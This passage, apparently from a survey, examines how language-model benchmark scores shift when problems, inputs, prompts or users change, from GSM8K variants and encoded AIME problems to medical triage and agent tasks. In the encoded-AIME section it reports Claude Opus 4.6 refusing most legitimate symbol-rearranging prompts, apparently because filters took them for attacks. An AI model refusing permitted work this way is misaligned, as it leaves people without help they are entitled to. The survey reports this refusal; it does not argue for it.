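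Whether the smaller drops are statistically significant depends on the test. Gemma 2 9B, for example, lost 7.9 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated its 87% on the original questions as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from it. Those scores have a standard deviation of 2.99 points, so their average has a standard error of 2.99/√50, or 0.42 points, and the drop is about 19 times as large.

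Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that the score on the original questions is also based on a sample, and called for a test that compares two samples. If we treat each score as coming from 100 independent questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points, so a difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that heavy statistical testing would add little to their study, but they accepted that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

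Neither test makes full use of the fact that the old and new problems share the same 100 templates. If the original numbers were nothing special, a model's score on the original set should fall among its scores on the 50 other sets. GPT-4o's original score is almost exactly in the middle of the others, but Gemma 2 9B's is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which would rarely happen by chance. So a few models probably did have an advantage on the original problems.

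That advantage need not come from memory. All the models took the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most models would do slightly worse on the new versions. The new versions do have more three-digit answers. In a separate check, two of the models made almost no mistakes in additions of that size, but larger numbers could still make a word problem harder because it takes more than a single addition. The weaker models were also more sensitive to difficulty. Adding two relevant clauses to make the problems harder lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview scored 94.0% on the harder problems. Even a slight increase in difficulty might lower a model like Gemma's score by several points.

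The irrelevant clauses had a far larger effect, too large for any choice of test to remove. But some of the added clauses are open to interpretation. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the answer in the answer key. Both o1 models subtracted it, and a person might too, assuming it was mentioned for a reason.

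Solved examples can show a model that irrelevant clauses don't matter. Eight such examples did not help Llama 3 8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with them, so at least these small models weren't just following a different convention. Newer models seem to have improved. In Golsefid's tests from August 2026, irrelevant sentences barely hurt the performance of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although sentences plainly off the subject are easier to ignore than clauses written to look useful.

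### Remapped numbers in 2026

Writing templates by hand is slow. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the process with a language model, GPT-OSS 120B. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, 72 in total. The system extracts the formula a + a/d, checks that it gives 72, picks the new values a = 30 and d = 5, and computes the new answer, 36. It must then change "half as many" to "a fifth as many". If it wrote "5 clips" instead, the correct answer would be 35, but the answer key would still say 36.

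GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of 2,000 GSM8K problems, and only those went into the system. After automatic checks, 732 altered problems remained. The published drops on these are large:

| Model | Accuracy on the 2,000 originals | Accuracy on the 732 altered problems | Published drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 |

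Barker and colleagues calculate every drop from a starting point of 100% because GPT-OSS had solved all the source problems, but Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had not. The source problems are the 1,885 of 2,000 originals that GPT-OSS solved. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the originals, and at most 115 of those were problems GPT-OSS failed. It therefore solved between 1,512 and 1,627 of the source problems, or 80% to 86%. If the 732 survivors are typical of the source problems, Gemma 4's drop is between 6 and 12 points and DeepSeek-R1's is between 1 and 7. The survivors may be simpler than average, which would make the drops larger, but the published figures for these two models are almost certainly too high.

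GPT-OSS's 12-point drop is harder to dismiss, though its baseline may also be too high. The team selected problems that GPT-OSS had solved once, and it may have solved some of them by luck. A second run on the unchanged originals would show how many. Some of the 89 altered problems it missed could also be faulty, since automatic checks rejected more than 60% of the candidates.

On two collections of shorter problems, MAWPS and MultiArith, no model lost more than 3.4 points even by the published method. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have gained on MAWPS, scoring 96.6% on the altered problems and at most 92.2% on the source problems. Every model took two to five times as long per question on the source problems, so the hardware or settings may have differed between runs, and cut-off answers may have lowered the scores on the source problems.

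### New inputs for familiar programs

Asking a model to predict a program's output avoids the problem of faulty answer keys, because running the program on a new input gives the right answer. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) used CRUXEval, a public benchmark in which a model reads a short Python function and an input and predicts what the function returns. For each of 684 functions, they generated ten new inputs by making small changes to the published one.

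They also tested the published inputs with the variables renamed. Later, they repeated the main test with a different prompt, in which they told the models to track data types and to expect some programs to crash. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published inputs | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.8 |
| New inputs | 79.6 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| Published inputs, variables renamed | 75.8 | 98.4 | 93.9 |
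| Published inputs, different prompt | 76.2 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| New inputs, different prompt | 76.0 | 99.3 | 96.9 |

GPT-5.2, OpenAI's main model when it came out in December 2025, scored 19.5 points lower on new inputs, while Gemini 3 Pro's score didn't drop. The new inputs can't have been much harder, because eleven open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lost only about one point on average.

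With the different prompt, GPT-5.2's gap between old and new inputs disappeared. This does not rule out memorisation, because the gap closed when accuracy on the published inputs fell by 23 points, while accuracy on the new ones barely moved. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the published functions with their published inputs, variable names and prompt, but between 76% and 80% whenever the team changed any of these.

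The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.2 recalled many of the published answers when given the exact text, and that its real ability under these settings was a little under 80%. Renaming a variable doesn't alter what the function returns, so a remembered answer would still have been correct, but the change seems to have stopped the model from recalling it. Spiess and colleagues only partly explain the fall that came with the different prompt. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 began to predict crashes in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, which is far too few to account for a fall of 23 points.

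GPT-5.2's low score of 76% to 80% may not reflect its best performance. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller and older model, scored 17 points higher on new inputs. The team suspects that compressing the smaller model made it less prone to overfitting. But they ran all three models with default settings, and a more ordinary explanation would be that the models reason for different lengths of time by default.

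A prompt's wording can easily make a model look less skilled than it is, as tests with inputs that crash a program show. The published prompt asks for the program's output and never mentions errors. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right error for 15% of these inputs and Gemini 3 Pro for 49%. After the team added a sentence and an example about errors, the figures rose to 81% and 98%.

### The same problem in a harder form

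Two other studies from 2026 keep the problem and its answer but make the text harder to read. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) rewrote logic questions, family puzzles, number series and walking directions to produce 1,108 questions. It replaced direct statements with double negations, "father" with longer chains of relatives, and digits with planet names or codes. It also added detours that cancel out.

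The reported average drops in accuracy without solved examples are 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini, each as a share of the model's original accuracy. GPT-5's average drop is about 21 percentage points. Its largest drop was in logic, where its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 98% to 56%.

Some of the rewrites don't mean the same as the originals. For example, the study disguises "humans are mammals" as a denial that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. In formal logic, denying "if P then Q" asserts P and denies Q, so the new sentence also asserts that something is not an animal, which the original doesn't.

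The same trouble affects questions that counted towards the scores. The study prints four that GPT-5 got wrong, one for each type of puzzle, and three of them appear to be faulty:

- **Logic.** The original says that a Japanese company made a certain video game. Read literally, the rewrite says that no such company exists and that one made the game.
- **Family.** V points at a boy and calls him the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes the boy V's brother. The rewrite refers to "my great-grandfather's only grandson", who is V's father, and then to that man's only son, who is V. GPT-5 answered that the boy is V's son. The key still says "brother".
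- **Directions.** Two men set off in opposite directions in the original. The printed rewrite leaves out "opposite", and GPT-5 assumed that they set off together.

The fourth error is real. GPT-5 worked out that the missing number in a series was 31, but answered with the number that would come after the end of the series.

Four printed examples can't establish how many of the 1,108 questions are faulty. Borah and colleagues had two people check every rewrite, and report that two students averaged up to 99% on both the original and rewritten questions. Such a high score seems unlikely if wrong answer keys were common, unless the students knew the intended answers. Until someone re-solves the rewritten questions without seeing the originals, GPT-5's 42-point drop on the logic questions is weak evidence about its reasoning.

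### Encoded competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) avoids such ambiguity by using changes that a program can exactly reverse. It applies 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some are mild, like adding "not not" before an adjective. Others reverse the letters of each word, alternate the letters of two different problems, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explains how to undo the change, except for "not not", which needs no explanation.

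GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-30B's fell by 47% and Nemotron-7B's by 53%. Some individual drops reach 100%, so these figures are probably relative to each model's original accuracy. All the models handled substituted words fairly well. The open-weight ones failed mostly where they had to put a text back together letter by letter. Splitting words into single letters breaks up the tokens that models normally process.

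The layout of the grid also mattered a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text was written back and forth along the rows, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B dropped from 16% to about 1%.

A model must now recover the text and solve the problem. If it recovers the text with probability d and then solves the problem with probability s, its accuracy is about d × s. A low score could come from a low d or a low s. An evaluator can distinguish these by also asking for the recovered text and scoring it separately.

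The limit on answer length may explain some of these failures. Golikov and colleagues stopped every answer at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. When the text was written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B solved no problems and used 27,000 tokens on average, so it probably reached the limit on many of them. Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column layout, so the limit explains much less of its failure there.

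Lengthy working may also reduce accuracy before it reaches any limit. In a second experiment, the team put several ordinary problems into one prompt and scored only the last. The open-weight models did worse on that problem than when they received it alone. A model that has spent thousands of tokens on decoding might also do worse on the mathematics that follows.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost as much as Nemotron-7B, but for a different reason. According to Golikov and colleagues, it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Refusing 52% of the prompts would be enough to cause that loss if the model answered the rest as accurately as usual. The published chart shades refusals and failed answers alike, so readers can't work out the actual refusal rate.

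A refusal and a wrong answer both leave the problem unsolved, but they call for different remedies. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack, since attackers hide instructions in codes. If so, changing the filter might restore most of Claude's score, while Qwen3-30B would need to get better at decoding. The two models sit side by side in a ranking by average drop, which doesn't show this difference.

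### Memory, difficulty or a bad question

Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the accuracy drops in their study to models copying reasoning steps from their training data, and Borah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Accuracy could also drop because the changed problems are harder or ambiguous, or because their format interferes with answering. These explanations can all be true of one test, and a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which ones are.

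Borah and colleagues offer separate evidence of memorisation, from a method that treats a model's unusually high confidence in a text as a sign that it trained on that text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method gave stronger signs of memorisation for the rewritten questions than for the originals. But the model can't have memorised the rewritten questions, because it came out in 2024, before they were written. Something else must have raised its confidence, perhaps the repetitive wording.

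The easiest rival explanation to test is that the changed problems are harder. As with GSM1k, the control is to give both versions to people, or to models that have no advantage on the originals. Open-weight models served as this control in the study by Spiess and colleagues, which is why its case for memorisation is the strongest of those from 2026. Difficulty also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, since the two are about equally difficult and differ mainly in how common they are.

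To catch ambiguous questions, people have to solve the changed version without seeing the original or the answer, as they did for GSM1k. Checking that the two versions look equivalent is less reliable, because a checker who knows the intended answer tends to interpret the new text to fit it.

To identify format problems, evaluators need to separately count refusals, unfinished answers and replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Giving the model a few solved examples also helps. If they restore most of the lost accuracy, as they did for GPT-4 in base 9, the first score understated the model's skill.

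None of these controls detects memory directly. A test can do that only if the remembered answer is now wrong, and the encoded AIME problems keep their original answers. A model that decodes one can still recall the published answer, so even GPT-5.4's small drop in accuracy doesn't show that it worked the problems out.

When the old answer is wrong for the changed problem, a model's error helps show how it went wrong. Suppose a model reads that Natalia sold clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May. If it answers 72, it has almost certainly recalled the original problem. If it answers 35, it has taken "a fifth" to mean five clips, and if it answers 37, it has probably just added wrongly.

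## Testing on real users' requests and in working settings

The requests people send to chat models vary with who and where the users are, and they change as users learn what a model can do. A request may be spread over a long conversation, depend on specialist knowledge, or require the model to operate other software. Tests on real requests are closer to actual use than tests on short, complete problems that evaluators wrote or altered, such as film reviews in biblical English and sums in base 9. They are also harder to score, because many real requests have no single right answer.

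### Requests from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum built their test, LENS, from WildChat, a collection of about a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. They kept the first request and the first reply from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

- by time, into 12 equal parts in date order, which they call months
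- by user, into eight groups, according to how early people started using the service and how many requests they sent per day
- by place, into nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo

Each of the 192 settings pairs a source of training data with a different target, such as Tokyo with California. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one copy of a base model on requests from the source and another on requests from the target, training both to imitate the OpenAI models' replies. Both copies then answered 100 further requests from the target, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better or declared a tie. They trained 81 models, one for each combination of 27 training sets (of 5,000 or 10,000 requests) and three base models (of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters).

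They also measured how far each source was from its target. Their main measure, MAUVE, starts by converting each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then sorts similar requests into clusters and counts what share of each sample falls into each cluster. This gives two distributions, P for the source and Q for the target. MAUVE compares both with mixtures of the two:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

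The mismatch between P and a mixture is the sum, over the clusters k, of

P(k) · log( P(k) / R(k) )

which is zero if the two are identical. The mismatch for Q has the same form. As λ goes from 0 to 1, R changes from Q into P, and the two mismatches trace out a curve. MAUVE rescales this curve and takes the area under it. The result is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions with no clusters in common.

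| Difference between source and target | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The results are for the model trained on the source. (The rows add up to slightly less than 100%, perhaps because some of the judge's verdicts were unreadable.)

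The size of a shift depends on how it is measured. User groups differ clearly when measured by MAUVE, but they differ no more than random samples do when measured by perplexity, which is how poorly a fine-tuned model predicts the target's requests. Part of the large difference between places may come from language, since one of the printed requests from Paris is in French, although the data was supposed to be all English.

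### What a 73% loss rate means

The 73% average loss is the mean of the "Lost" column across all 192 settings, not a fall in accuracy. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the decided comparisons. Models trained on older requests lost 54% of theirs, so they did only slightly worse than the models they were compared with. A loss rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing replies were, so a model that is always a little worse could lose every comparison and still be useful.

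The design partly explains why age mattered so little. When month 7 was the target, the rival model was trained on a random sample from months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its training requests came from the target month. Training it on that month alone might have produced a larger gap.

The results for user groups and places are harder to explain. In both cases, the outside model lost at least 98% of the decided comparisons, even though the user groups were more similar by MAUVE than the months were. Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the model trained on Tokyo's requests lost 77% of its comparisons.

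Near-duplicate requests are one possible cause. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but in a manual check they found several variations of one template among the most active users' requests. Requests from a region with few users could also include near-duplicates, since two of the printed requests from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about American college sports. If the rival's training data contained near copies of the test requests, the rival had an advantage much like the one contamination gives. Training two models on separate samples from the same group and checking that they win equally often would be a useful control. Seegmiller and Preum ran such a control for MAUVE but report none for the loss rates.

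LENS is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' requests and then gains customers of another kind. It provides little evidence about ChatGPT, whose developer can train on far more requests from many more kinds of people. The study did not test whether one fixed version of ChatGPT did worse on later or foreign requests. It used OpenAI's models only to write the training replies and to act as the judge.

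### Requests that arrive in pieces

LENS uses only the first message of each conversation, but people often add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) used simulated users to compare requests given in full with requests revealed over several messages. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower in the longer conversations, according to the abstract (an overview figure gives 35%). The models often guessed at missing details, produced a full answer too early and then relied on it too much. A model's best attempts at a task got only somewhat worse, and most of the loss came from a wider gap between its best and worst attempts at the same task.

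Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to miscommunication between user and model. They added a component that rewrites the user's scattered messages as one explicit instruction, and this recovered much of the lost performance, which is good evidence that the models had the necessary skill. But someone who uses a model without such a component still gets the worse answer, so any evaluation of the service as people use it should count the loss.

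### Altered messages from patients

Medicine is the specialist field with the most tests of this kind. Wang and colleagues (2023) used synthetic patient records from DDXPlus. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) used some messages from real patients. Its test set had 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 questions attached to synthetic summaries of cancer patients, each altered in nine ways. The edits included typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, hesitant wording and dramatic ("colorful") wording. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model answered every version three times. Llama 3 8B then extracted three recommendations from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a test or other resource.

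Models can change their advice even when the message stays the same, so the team subtracted the rate of change between repeated runs on the original message. The edits changed the advice on managing at home in 5 to 13 more cases per hundred than repeated runs did. The increase was 7.0 per hundred for typing errors and 12.9 for colorful wording. Advice on seeing a clinician changed less, in 0.9 to 5.4 more cases per hundred.

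Overall accuracy did not change, so an ordinary accuracy drop would have missed all this. The mix of errors did change, because the share of patients wrongly told to manage at home rose by 1.8 to 5.9 points. (Men and women were not affected equally, which is a question of bias.)

In a second test, on 1,333 exam-style cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every type of edit. Swapping the patient's gender, adding spaces and writing everything in capitals all lowered accuracy by about the same amount, which is strange for such different edits. Something common to all the altered runs may have contributed, and rerunning the unaltered cases through the same procedure would test this.

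A doctor might also react to the dramatic wording in such tests, so *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians. The models answered 6,232 scenarios, and the physicians judged 2,454 of them. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians on the original version. On the originals, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. Colorful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the originals but never lost more than 3.6 points.

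The team then repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over the edits, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still lost about 3.5 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. (The published figure for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 is 14.2, but the three results behind it average 10.9.) These losses are evidence that the models are sensitive to the edits, since they occurred on cases where the edit did not sway most physicians. The physicians' own accuracy changed by less than a point, but this doesn't show that they were steady, because the analysis excluded every case in which their majority changed.

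The errors went in different directions in the two studies. In the first, the edits led to more advice to stay at home. In the second, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. The studies used different models and answer keys, which could explain the difference. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues claim only that the edits change recommendations, and do not expect a particular edit to always shift them in the same direction.

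Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, found models more robust than they had expected. They added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, and deleted words. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases. These cases overlap, because the study counted each of its 72 combinations of model, task and edit three or four times under different measures. Its tasks were also less sensitive to small edits than medical advice is. A medical abstract's subject is usually still clear after a few typing errors, but a small edit can change a close decision about whether to see a doctor.

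### When the right answer is "none of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient's story unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. The table gives accuracy on those 68.

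| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.7% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1's drop is only six questions, barely more than chance could explain. The larger drops are not due to chance, but Bedi and colleagues go too far in treating any drop as a sign of pattern matching. The altered question is harder because a model can no longer recognise the right treatment and must reject every treatment listed. Models may also be reluctant to choose "none". Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase would test for that reluctance, since the original answer would still be available.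 Physicians' scores on the altered questions would show how much harder those questions are.

### A health service for the public

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, for 960 replies. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department.

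Half the descriptions were borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both reasonable. In these, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of replies when the description included no reassurance from family or friends, and in 13.3% when it mentioned that one of them had played down the symptoms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, though the abstract describes this as most of them. The reassurance therefore made the recommendations less stable, but did not clearly make them less urgent.

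Adding normal test results had a much larger effect. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the service displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions that described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also reported normal test results, although those results did not make the patient any safer.

The study found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 replies (52%). However, those 64 replies cover only two medical scenarios, and 28 of the 33 errors concern the same asthma attack. The service made no such errors in four textbook emergencies, including stroke. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test forced the service to reply with a single letter and did not let it ask questions, as patients normally would.

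Written descriptions are also realistic only if patients report everything relevant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 British adults imagined having a medical problem and decided what to do, most of them after consulting GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The researchers scored these decisions, so the results depended on what people told the model and how they interpreted its reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that people leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice. A model's score on complete descriptions may therefore overstate how much it helps patients.

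Most of the models in these medical tests are now old. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave exact or acceptable advice on urgency in 88.7% of replies to respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82.0% and Grok 4.1 in 75.3%. The study used unaltered questions, so its scores don't show whether newer models are less sensitive to wording than older ones.

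### Agents with faulty instructions and tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as file readers and calendars. Each step depends on earlier ones, so one misread instruction can spoil everything after it. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models at or near the frontier in mid-2026. They used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves many ordinary software applications.

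They made 12 altered versions of each task, or 300 per model on each benchmark. In each version, they changed the user's request, the written procedure, the notes from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error. A language model checked that every version could still be solved.

In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition adds. The buyer's shares trade at 17.1 times earnings, it buys the target at 4.5 times earnings, and the target earns $466 million, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes. The agent could still have opened a presentation where the figure appeared twice, or asked the user for it. It did neither and reported 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

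The table lists the models by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The "lost" columns give the drop as a share of the original score.

| Model | Index | APEX-Agents, clean → altered | Lost | Toolathlon, clean → altered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
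| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
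| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in both benchmarks, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. Frontier models in 2026 are therefore still sensitive to faulty information in long tasks, although some did only slightly worse on APEX-Agents.

Stronger models tended to lose less, but the evidence for this is weak. The rank correlation between capability and robustness, calculated from the table, is about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon. With ten models, it would have to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. But one of them, Kimi-K3, lost 2.5% on APEX-Agents and had the lowest clean score of all, 28 points below its predecessor's. Something other than the alterations probably lowered that clean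 score.

The ranking of individual models is even less certain, because each model attempted each version only once. Qwen3.8-Max's clean score on Toolathlon means it solved three of 25 tasks. If it had solved two, its loss would be 11% instead of 41%. GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0 is impossible with 25 pass-or-fail tasks, and the paper doesn't explain it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may also have had an advantage, because Xu and colleagues used it to choose what to alter in each task.

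Among the five models with detailed results, the most harmful alterations were faulty procedures and irrelevant additions on APEX-Agents, and missing information in the user's request on Toolathlon. Success rates don't capture all of the harm. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on an altered task, it used 73% more tokens on average than on clean ones. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase.

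Xu and colleagues also read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task but failed an altered version. In 27 of them, the agent never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion, and it never suggested in any of the 30 that its instructions, notes or tools were wrong. The most common mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Some of the 30 failures may be due to chance, since the agent had only one try at each version.

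## Choosing the instructions, the examples and the answer format

Whether a model looks robust can depend on the prompt, even on the same data. In the study by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-5.2 lost 19.5 points on new program inputs with one prompt and almost nothing with another.

If a model's accuracy with prompt p is A_p on ordinary inputs and B_p on shifted inputs, its accuracy drop is A_p − B_p. A prompt that lowers both scores by the same amount makes the model look weaker but leaves the drop unchanged. The drop changes only if the choice of prompt affects accuracy more on one kind of input than on the other.

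### Solved examples

Wang, Chen and colleagues repeated their film-review test from *DecodingTrust* with eight solved examples in the prompt. The examples were either ordinary review sentences or sentences rewritten in the same style as the test. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For prompts with examples, the figure is an average over three sets of examples.

| Test sentences | Model | No examples | Ordinary examples | Same-style examples |
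|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-3.5 | 88.7 | 90.7 | – |
| Tweet | GPT-3.5 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Shakespeare | GPT-3.5 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 74.2 |
| Poetry | GPT-3.5 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 78.9 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 94.4 | 95.9 | – |
| Tweet | GPT-4 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Shakespeare | GPT-4 | 83.1 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| Poetry | GPT-4 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 89.2 |

Ordinary examples already show the model the task and the allowed labels, so any further gain from examples in the same style as the test inputs should come from the style. GPT-3.5 gains more than six further points on Shakespeare and poetry but none on tweets, a style that was probably common in its training data. GPT-4 gains about one point at most.

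The examples may have helped GPT-3.5 understand old-fashioned English. They may also have taught it to choose a label even when a sentence is garbled. In a different test in *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 often replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, which counted as a wrong answer. *DecodingTrust* doesn't report how often GPT-3.5 replied this way to the rewritten reviews.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on Shakespearean sentences drops by 24 points without examples in the prompt, 23 with ordinary examples and 16 with examples in the same style. All three drops are measured from its accuracy on the original sentences with ordinary examples. The 16-point drop is the relevant figure for a company that knows its users write in an unusual style and can put examples of that style in the prompt. It is too low an estimate for a style that nobody expected.

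The second experiment changed the examples but not the test questions. The models answered the 855 news questions from 2020 after seeing five solved examples, which were either other news questions or questions on a different subject. The table converts the published percentages into counts, rounded to whole questions.

| Subject of the examples | GPT-3.5 right | wrong | refused | GPT-4 right | wrong | refused |
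|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 628 | 91 | 136 | 662 | 67 | 126 |
| News | 616 | 228 | 11 | 722 | 86 | 48 |
| Global facts | 581 | 220 | 54 | 728 | 97 | 30 |
| US foreign policy | 582 | 205 | 68 | 663 | 50 | 141 |
| Moral scenarios | 556 | 233 | 66 | 653 | 70 | 132 |
| Machine learning | 543 | 178 | 134 | 638 | 51 | 166 |

With news examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.1%, but it almost stopped refusing and its wrong answers rose from 91 to 228. An evaluator who reported only accuracy would miss both changes. Examples about machine learning barely changed how often it refused, but its wrong answers nearly doubled and it got 85 fewer questions right.

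GPT-4 benefited from examples close to the test. News and global facts brought it at least 60 more right answers, for 19 to 30 more wrong ones. Machine-learning examples made it more cautious, with 40 more refusals. One possible explanation is that solved examples similar to the test questions show a model that it is expected to answer such questions. (Wang, Chen and colleagues write that GPT-4's accuracy when answering was higher with every set of examples than without any. In their table it is slightly lower for news, global facts and moral scenarios.)

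### The description of the task

*DecodingTrust* also varied the instructions, using AdvGLUE, a collection of sentences that earlier researchers had altered to fool older language models. Although these inputs are adversarial, the effect of the prompt is still informative. One prompt gave a basic description of the task, another gave a more detailed one, and a third warned that somebody might have altered the text to mislead the model. "Invalid" is the share of replies to altered text that were not among the permitted answers.

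| Model | Instructions | Ordinary text | Altered text | Accuracy drop | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Basic | 79.1% | 67.4% | 11.8 | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Detailed | 74.2% | 63.2% | 11.0 | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Warning | 78.5% | 64.1% | 14.4 | 9.8% |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 87.6% | 78.2% | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | Detailed | 83.7% | 74.8% | 9.0 | 1.2% |
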